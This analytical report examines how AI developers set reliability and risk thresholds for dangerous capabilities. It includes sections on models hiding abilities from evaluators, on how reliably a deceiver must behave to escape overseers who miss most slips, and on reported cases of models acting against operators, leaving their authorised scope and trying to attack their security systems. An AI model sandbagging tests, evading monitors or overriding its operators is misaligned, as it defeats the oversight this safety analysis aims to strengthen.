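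### Whether good behaviour is evidence

Some people who work on AI safety argue that once models are good enough at deception, developers should stop trusting behavioural tests, whatever the results. For example, a developer might test models of increasing size for the abilities that deception requires and find that scores rise at first, then fall for the largest models. Abilities usually grow with size, so a more natural explanation than a real decline may be that the largest models are hiding what they can do.

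One objection is that the suspicion becomes impossible to disprove if finding no deception doesn't count against it. If seeing deception in a test is evidence that a model is deceptive, not seeing it must be at least slight evidence that it isn't. If the test could only raise the developer's suspicion, the developer should have been more suspicious before running it.

Distinguishing clumsy deceivers from skilled ones shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, a clumsy deceiver or a skilled deceiver, and that a test always catches clumsy deceivers but never catches skilled ones. If the test finds nothing, the model can't be a clumsy deceiver, so it is equally likely to be honest or a skilled deceiver. The probability that it is deceptive has fallen from two-thirds to a half, consistent with the reply, but the probability that it is a skilled deceiver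 has risen from a third to a half.

The same calculation shows why a clean result becomes less reassuring as models improve. In each row of the table, the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is deceptive:

| Before the test | Probability of deception after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 80% honest, 15% clumsy, 5% skilled | 5.9% |
| 80% honest, 5% clumsy, 15% skilled | 15.8% |

In the first row, the test removes most of the suspicion. In the second, it removes only about a fifth, because most of the deceivers the developer worries about would pass. Real tests presumably catch skilled deceivers some of the time, so their value would decline gradually rather than vanish at a particular level.

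Developers can also use behavioural tests to probe for hidden abilities. One approach is to use small models, which are too weak to deceive anyone, as a baseline and study how results change with size. Another is to impair a large model, for instance by adding noise to its internal calculations. Damage shouldn't improve performance, so if the impaired model does better on a test, the original was probably hiding some of its ability. These checks are most useful for models that are only just able to hide an ability. A much more capable model might anticipate them, and developers would then need evidence from its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

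People have found it hard to agree where that point lies. One sceptical response was that a model skilled enough to fool its developers completely would probably have done something far more noticeable already. But a model could recognise that it should hide an ability without being able to do anything dramatic with it, so tests may be misleading for a long time while nothing else seems wrong.

This gives developers a reason to set a threshold for deceptive ability even if no deception has occurred. They could set it low enough that they still trust behavioural tests of models below it, and require other kinds of evidence for any model above it. This would protect the evidence used for every other threshold, since a developer can't rely on a low score for hacking or biology if the model may have scored low on purpose. Developers would also have to set the threshold cautiously, because by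 the time a system deceives evaluators in most of its attempts, a large share of their earlier measurements may already be wrong.

### Deciding what counts as deception

Before evaluators can calculate these rates, they have to label individual outputs as deceptive or not. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, that requires knowing what the system believes and what it intends. Ren and colleagues infer belief from consistent answers, which is reasonable for a fact about poverty rates but harder to do for a statement such as "I tested this code thoroughly". For intent, they designed scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, such as a press release or a grant proposal, rather than checking each case.

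A model told to role-play as a zoo's marketing assistant might be trying to mislead a visitor, or it might be playing a part for a user who knows that mammoths are extinct. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional set-ups for this reason. They also avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because a model that changes its answer in response might have changed its mind. Evaluators who used different exclusion rules would get a different dishonesty rate from the same model.

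MASK counts only false statements, so it would miss a system that misleads a regulator by leaving out one crucial result. Such an omission may be at least as effective as a false statement and harder to prove. Counting omissions would be difficult, though, because every summary leaves something out and evaluators would have to decide what the reader was entitled to know.

Even when people agree that a model's behaviour counts as subversive, it can be hard to judge whether the behaviour is unsafe. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 took subversive action against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios. These scenarios test whether the model acts without prompting against people with highly unethical aims. xAI's example is an operator who intends to flood a village. Many people would want some intervention in that case, but others would be alarmed by any system that decides for itself when to work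 against its operator. The 14% figure therefore doesn't show whether the model should have scored lower or higher.

Labelling errors matter most when a threshold requires deception to be very rare. Suppose a system deceives in one run out of 1,000, and a judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. In 100,000 runs, the judge will flag 100 real deceptions and 999 honest runs, so about ten out of eleven flags are false. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A developer can't enforce a limit of one in 1,000 with that judge unless people review the flagged runs. The same judge would be accurate enough for a 50% limit like xAI's.

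### Whether a deceiver has to be nearly perfect

If one slip is enough to expose a deception, a system might need to be extraordinarily reliable to keep one up. An early public discussion of this took place in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023), a post about how to avoid a catastrophe from AI systems with harmful aims. A reader argued that AI systems weren't reliable enough for deception to be the main worry. GPT-4, then the leading model, still made mistakes when multiplying moderately large numbers. If developers couldn't make systems nearly perfect at the jobs they were built for, the reader saw no reason to expect those systems to be nearly perfect at deception.

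Karnofsky agreed that AI systems at the time were unreliable at almost everything, but he expected that to change. Companies would work on reliability because customers want it, and larger models trained on better data would probably become more reliable anyway. A system that made extremely few mistakes in its ordinary work might also make very few when deceiving people.

The reader next argued that in many areas of computing, making a method more reliable takes little extra computation. If a method gives the right answer two-thirds of the time and its errors are independent, running it *k* times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error shrink exponentially, roughly as e^(−k/10) in the reader's illustration. By that formula, the chance of error is about 5% after 30 runs and 0.1% after 69, so the extra reliability takes a little more than twice as much computation.

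Neural networks had improved much more slowly. When developers used *k* times as much computing power, errors fell roughly in proportion to k^(−α), and the reader noted only that α was well below one. If α were 0.5, cutting errors from 5% to 0.1% would take 2,500 times as much computing power. The reader concluded that a system aiming for a 99.9% chance of not getting caught would have to make a very noticeable effort, and might do its official task worse as a result.

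Karnofsky doubted that sustained deception would take so much effort. People are also unreliable, he argued, but they can be very reliable when it matters, because they recognise what is both important and uncertain and check it more carefully. Some work undercover, and many more hide from colleagues every day that they would fire them if they could. Most of the time this takes little effort, because they are behaving normally. He conceded that people need to notice the rare situation that calls for something different, and that if noticing it took a lot of effort, they would have to make that effort constantly.

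He also questioned whether near-perfection was necessary, since plenty of behaviour is ambiguous and developers may dismiss a strange incident as a bug. This is probably the most important point in the exchange, because it lowers how reliable a deceiver has to be. Suppose a system has to keep up a deception over 10,000 independent interactions and gives itself away in 0.1% of them. Its chance of lasting is about 0.005% if every slip exposes it, but about 90% if overseers recognise only one slip in 100 as deception.

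So the reader's argument is strong where overseers investigate every anomaly, but much weaker where they don't. Ordinary unreliability also makes deception somewhat harder to detect, because odd behaviour stands out less in a system that often makes mistakes. Greater reliability would then make slips rarer but easier to notice.

Whether developers would notice the effort depends on what they can compare it with. They could detect a model that used 100 times the usual computing power, but a 10% increase would be hard to spot on tasks where usage already varies several times over from run to run. Neither side had measurements of how much computing power concealment takes, and the reader's scaling argument was about errors in general. Rabanser and colleagues later gave that argument some support when they found that the reliability of AI agents had improved much more slowly than their accuracy.

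Reliability also matters less for a short deception. A system with a 1% chance of exposure in each interaction has a 61% chance of getting through 50 interactions undetected, but almost no chance of getting through 1,000. Fifty could be enough to pass an evaluation or finish a single operation, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for only days. A system that has to deceive different overseers for years must be far more reliable, unless it can recover after they become suspicious. As with an intruder in a network, its chance of succeeding before it is detected depends on both its success rate and its detection rate, so a deceiver with a modest success rate can still be dangerous if its failures look innocent.

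## How the required level of reliability is set

Someone has to choose the success rate at which a system crosses a safety threshold, because a test can only show how often the system succeeds. So far, people have based this choice on how reliable skilled humans are at the same work, on how much harm a society will tolerate, or on an overall judgement of the evidence. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. For example, a system that breaks into a network in three out of ten attempts might be less reliable than a good human hacker but still cause far more harm than a society will tolerate, and the company that built it might judge it to be under the threshold.

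### As reliable as a skilled person

Many capability thresholds compare models with people, as when Anthropic asks whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. People fail too, so a substitute doesn't have to succeed every time. METR's human testers have an estimated success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks, based on a curve fitted to their results.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses that curve to define a human-relative time horizon. This is the longest task length at which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's testers. METR's curve becomes a straight line if success is written as log-odds:

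ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how far the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. If a_h and b_h are the values for people, the two lines cross where

log₂(t) = (a − a_h) / (b − b_h)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but it outperforms the human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. At that length, both succeed a little over a third of the time, so a system can match people and still look unreliable. On the two-hour tasks in the earlier example, the success rates estimated from the curves are about 53% for GPT-5 and 47% for the testers. GPT-5 would therefore cross a two-hour threshold based on human performance. It also crossed the threshold under a 50% rule, but not under an 80% rule.

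The task length at which AI systems match people's success rate (the human-relative horizon) has doubled every 1.9 months, while the length at which they succeed half the time (the 50% horizon) has doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, systems would match people on month-long tasks by December 2026 but would not reach a 50% success rate on them until November 2030. These dates are so far apart because the human curve predicts that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so systems could match them with a success rate far below 50%.

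The horizon could also grow explosively, because the denominator in the formula approaches zero as b approaches b_h. If a system also has the better a, an infinite horizon just means that it is more reliable than people at tasks of every length. A 50% horizon, by contrast, could become infinite only if long tasks were no harder than short ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 nearly reached that point. Its b was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 440 minutes. The post's author warns against reading much into the exact figure. If Claude's b had been 0.41 and its 50% horizon had stayed the same, the formula would have given a figure nearly a thousand times smaller.

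A flatter curve doesn't always mean that a system has improved. One commenter suspected that Claude's result came partly from surprisingly poor performance on shorter tasks, and the author agreed that its value of *a* was slightly worse than that of earlier models. If a system beats people on long tasks and then gets worse at short ones, its curve flattens and its human-relative horizon grows, so a developer using this measure could wrongly conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

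The human baseline is a larger problem. METR plays down its testers' success rates because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 would also fall short of the human baseline on two-hour tasks, because people would complete about 68% of them.

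The projected date at which AI systems overtake people on tasks of every length changes less, moving from September 2026 to December 2026 with the stronger baseline, and to April 2027 if people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. But these dates assume that horizons follow a curve that reaches infinity at a definite time. The author finds statistical support for that curve but cautions that the result depends heavily on which models the analysis includes.

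When the required level is based on human scores, it depends on which people are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test in which the model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 experts with PhDs and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold". Astra scored 48.4%. Using the median expert's score would have set a lower threshold, and using the best expert's score would have set a higher one. With only 12 experts, one or two unusual scores near the top could also shift the threshold noticeably.

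Human performance is a natural standard when the worry is that a system could replace an expert. It makes less sense when the system can try far more often than any person, because a standard based on human success rates leaves out the number of attempts. If an expert and a system both succeed on 3% of attempts, but the expert has time for two attempts a year and the system can make a thousand, the system can do far more harm despite being equally reliable.

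### Working back from tolerated harm

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a developer could use one to set a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how an ability could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

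In the simplest such model, people make N attempts a year and each succeeds with probability p, so the expected number of successes is Np. If society tolerates at most L successes a year, then

p ≤ L / N

With 1,000 attempts a year and at most 0.01 successes tolerated, which means one success per century on average, the success rate must stay below 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Other inputs give very different limits:

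| Attempts a year | Tolerated successes a year | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first rows might suit a biological attack and the last rows a common kind of fraud. If 0.01 successes a year are tolerated, a system that succeeds on 30% of attempts would be acceptable only if people made no more than about one attempt every 30 years.

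An AI system can also increase N. If automation raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, the limit would fall to 1 in a million.

For harms that already happen without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. Suppose attackers already succeed on 2 in 100,000 attempts. If society tolerates 1 additional success per 100,000 attempts, the limit with AI becomes 3 in 100,000. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It remains unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems that competitors have already released. If it does, each company's release could make the next one look less risky.

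The limit for each danger also depends on how many dangers share the total. The American space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards during a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If the 0.01 were split equally among cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with 1,000 attempts a year at each, the limit per attempt would be 1 in 300,000.

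Safeguards can raise the acceptable success rate by stopping attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of test requests meant to talk it into helping with hacking. If safeguards permanently stopped that share of 1,000 attempts, 85 would remain and the acceptable success rate would rise to about 1 in 8,500.

But an attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. In another test, OpenAI accounts for this by counting the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, which is pass^k applied to the safeguard.

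### When reliability is the danger

Engineers in other industries have long worked with limits of this kind. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance under which failures that prevent an aircraft from safely flying on and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

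Limits on aircraft failures and on dangerous AI abilities use the same arithmetic, since both cap the rate of a bad event. That event is a failure for an aircraft but a success for an AI system attempting something dangerous. An aircraft maker's customers and its regulator want the same reliability. An AI developer's customers also want reliable systems, but a system that makes fewer mistakes in ordinary programming will probably also make fewer in an attack.

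Redundancy makes aircraft safer. If two independent flight controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. When someone misuses an AI system, redundancy helps the attacker, who can try repeatedly, and the developer has to add redundancy another way, for example by putting several independent safeguards between the attacker and the model.

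Using aviation's level of reliability to define "able" would therefore be a serious mistake, because a system that broke into hospitals on 30% of attempts would count as incapable. Aviation's burden of proof does carry over, however. Engineers treat a part as unsafe until they have shown that it rarely fails, and some AI developers similarly act on any dangerous ability they can't rule out.

Other industries also don't agree on how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If 1,000 attempts a year could each kill 1,000 people, the first figure would limit each attempt's chance of success to 1 in a billion, and the second to 1 in 100 trillion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and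 few appear to have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

### Whether the inputs are too uncertain

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and some paths to harm may not have occurred to anyone. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know most about the people who might misuse them. If a developer's estimate of N is wrong by a factor of 100, the limit on p is wrong by the same factor.

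But a capability threshold depends on the same guesses, even if they are left unstated. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards only once a system succeeds on 10% of attempts. If it tolerates 0.01 successes a year, it is assuming one attempt a decade. If it expects 1,000 attempts a year, it is accepting up to 100 successes. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make such decisions implicitly when they release a model. A company with no explicit limit on risk may also accept far more danger in one field than in another without noticing.

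This reply shows that developers still have to guess if they leave out the number, but it doesn't show that stating the number makes the guess accurate. A company that wants to release a model can choose a low N as easily as it can decide that the model falls short of "substituting" for an expert. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and suggest bringing in outside assessors. They also suggest splitting the estimate into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and having different people estimate each step.

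Splitting the estimate would make it harder for anyone to steer the total, but errors in the same direction would multiply. If five assessors each guessed too low by a factor of three, the combined estimate would be too low by a factor of 243. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions rather than determine them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

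Even a rough calculation can show that a capability threshold is wrong by several orders of magnitude, or that testing won't be enough. Evaluators would need to see the system fail about 300,000 times in a row to confirm a success rate below 1 in 100,000, so a developer that accepts such a limit will have to rely mostly on safeguards and restricting access.

### How developers decided in 2026

In the best-known decisions of 2026, developers made an overall judgement from many kinds of evidence. They did not compare AI systems' success curves with people's or calculate a limit from the amount of harm they would tolerate.

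OpenAI reached its decision about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra did.

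At the first stage, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The standard of proof for this step was that the company could not rule out the ability. More than three weeks later, it concluded that Astra had the ability.

For the final decision, OpenAI published a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any of them lets it run code of its choice. A model could therefore get a perfect score by succeeding in only one of its five attempts at each flaw.

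OpenAI also warned that the score might be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead recalled a different one from its training. OpenAI then tested it on 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had known about.

Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it gained full control, starting with only an ordinary user's permissions.

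These expert-led tests are probably the most persuasive part of the case, because finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is what the threshold describes. OpenAI in effect required at least one success. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published examples come from only a few. *Path to Astra* does not specify how many systems would be enough or how often the model had to succeed. OpenAI wrote that its investigation "all together" led to the conclusion.

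OpenAI was more specific about biology. In Astra's system card, it gave indicative thresholds for four tests related to the Critical level. It based these thresholds on expert advice, which for the last three tests included a survey of 14 outside experts. The table shows the best reported result from Astra or a version trained not to refuse.

| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Best result |
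|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will package successfully | correlation of 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | R² of 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | composite score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together | error score of 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

An outsider can see that Astra fell short of all four thresholds. But the thresholds apply to the accuracy of predictions, not to how often someone using the model would succeed in doing something harmful. OpenAI says most of them were difficult to set and it expects to change them. They are still more informative than a bare conclusion, because a reader who thinks 0.60 is too high can object to that number.

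Anthropic has relied more on qualitative judgement in biology. Its CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones, and only CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The decision therefore depended on the difference between significantly helping such a group and replacing its experts, which the threshold does not quantify.

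Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5 in July. When it later released Claude Sonnet 5.5, it again treated the model as having CB-1 abilities and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Using an earlier model as a reference point saves work and makes decisions more consistent, but any mistake about the earlier model can carry over to the later one.

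The company also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. The model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such exercises are probably closer to the real threat than a written test. But they involve few people, and it is hard to turn an expert's opinion that the advice was poor into an estimate of how often it would be good enough.

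*RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary, reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also put less weight on whether a model had crossed a yes-or-no threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. It adds that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests, which left more to judgement.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a different kind of reliability, namely how consistently the model followed limits. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI wanted this kind of reliability, just as an aircraft maker wants its planes to be reliable.

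*Path to Astra* does not give a maximum acceptable rate for attempts to attack the security systems around a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model never tried this in tests designed to tempt it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Numbers, discretion and who should choose

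Critics have long objected to decisions of this kind. In his 2025 post on companies' evaluation reports, Stein-Perlman complained that developers often reported that a model did well on dangerous tasks, then declared it safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology partly address this complaint, but the announcement about Astra's hacking ability does not, although a company invites less suspicion when it declares its own model dangerous than when it declares it safe.

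The frameworks behind these reports have the same weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether they gave measurable thresholds for dangerous abilities.

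None of the twelve stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody could use the definition to calculate a limit on the success rate.

Low scores don't necessarily mean companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promised, and they describe their criteria as an aspiration for a young industry. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework that came third. Some results are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues found no company with specific numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, but Meta's 2026 framework gives example refusal rates.

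Companies can reasonably argue for keeping discretion instead of binding themselves to a fixed test score. OpenAI has retired several hacking tests because its models had reached the top of the scale. It also dropped a biology test with an indicative threshold of 30%, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting that only one of five candidates was correct. If OpenAI had bound itself to that threshold, a flaw in the test could have determined whether it released a model.

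But discretion also lets a company move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded, and the final version omitted them. xAI may have had good reasons. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish and explain their changes, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework.

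*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows established standards in placing the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before the risk analysis. If a company chooses the required level of reliability after seeing the test results, that level can't constrain its decision. A company can set a provisional level before testing and still keep most of its flexibility, as long as it explains any departure from that level.

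If some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, outside auditors could check it. Stelling and colleagues accept that auditing can provide accountability even when a company makes no firm public commitment. The auditors would still need to know what result should have stopped the release.

Auditors also can't decide how much harm is acceptable. That choice involves weighing lives against scientific and economic benefits, and many of the people who bear the risk have no say in what a company does. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to make this decision, but encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now.
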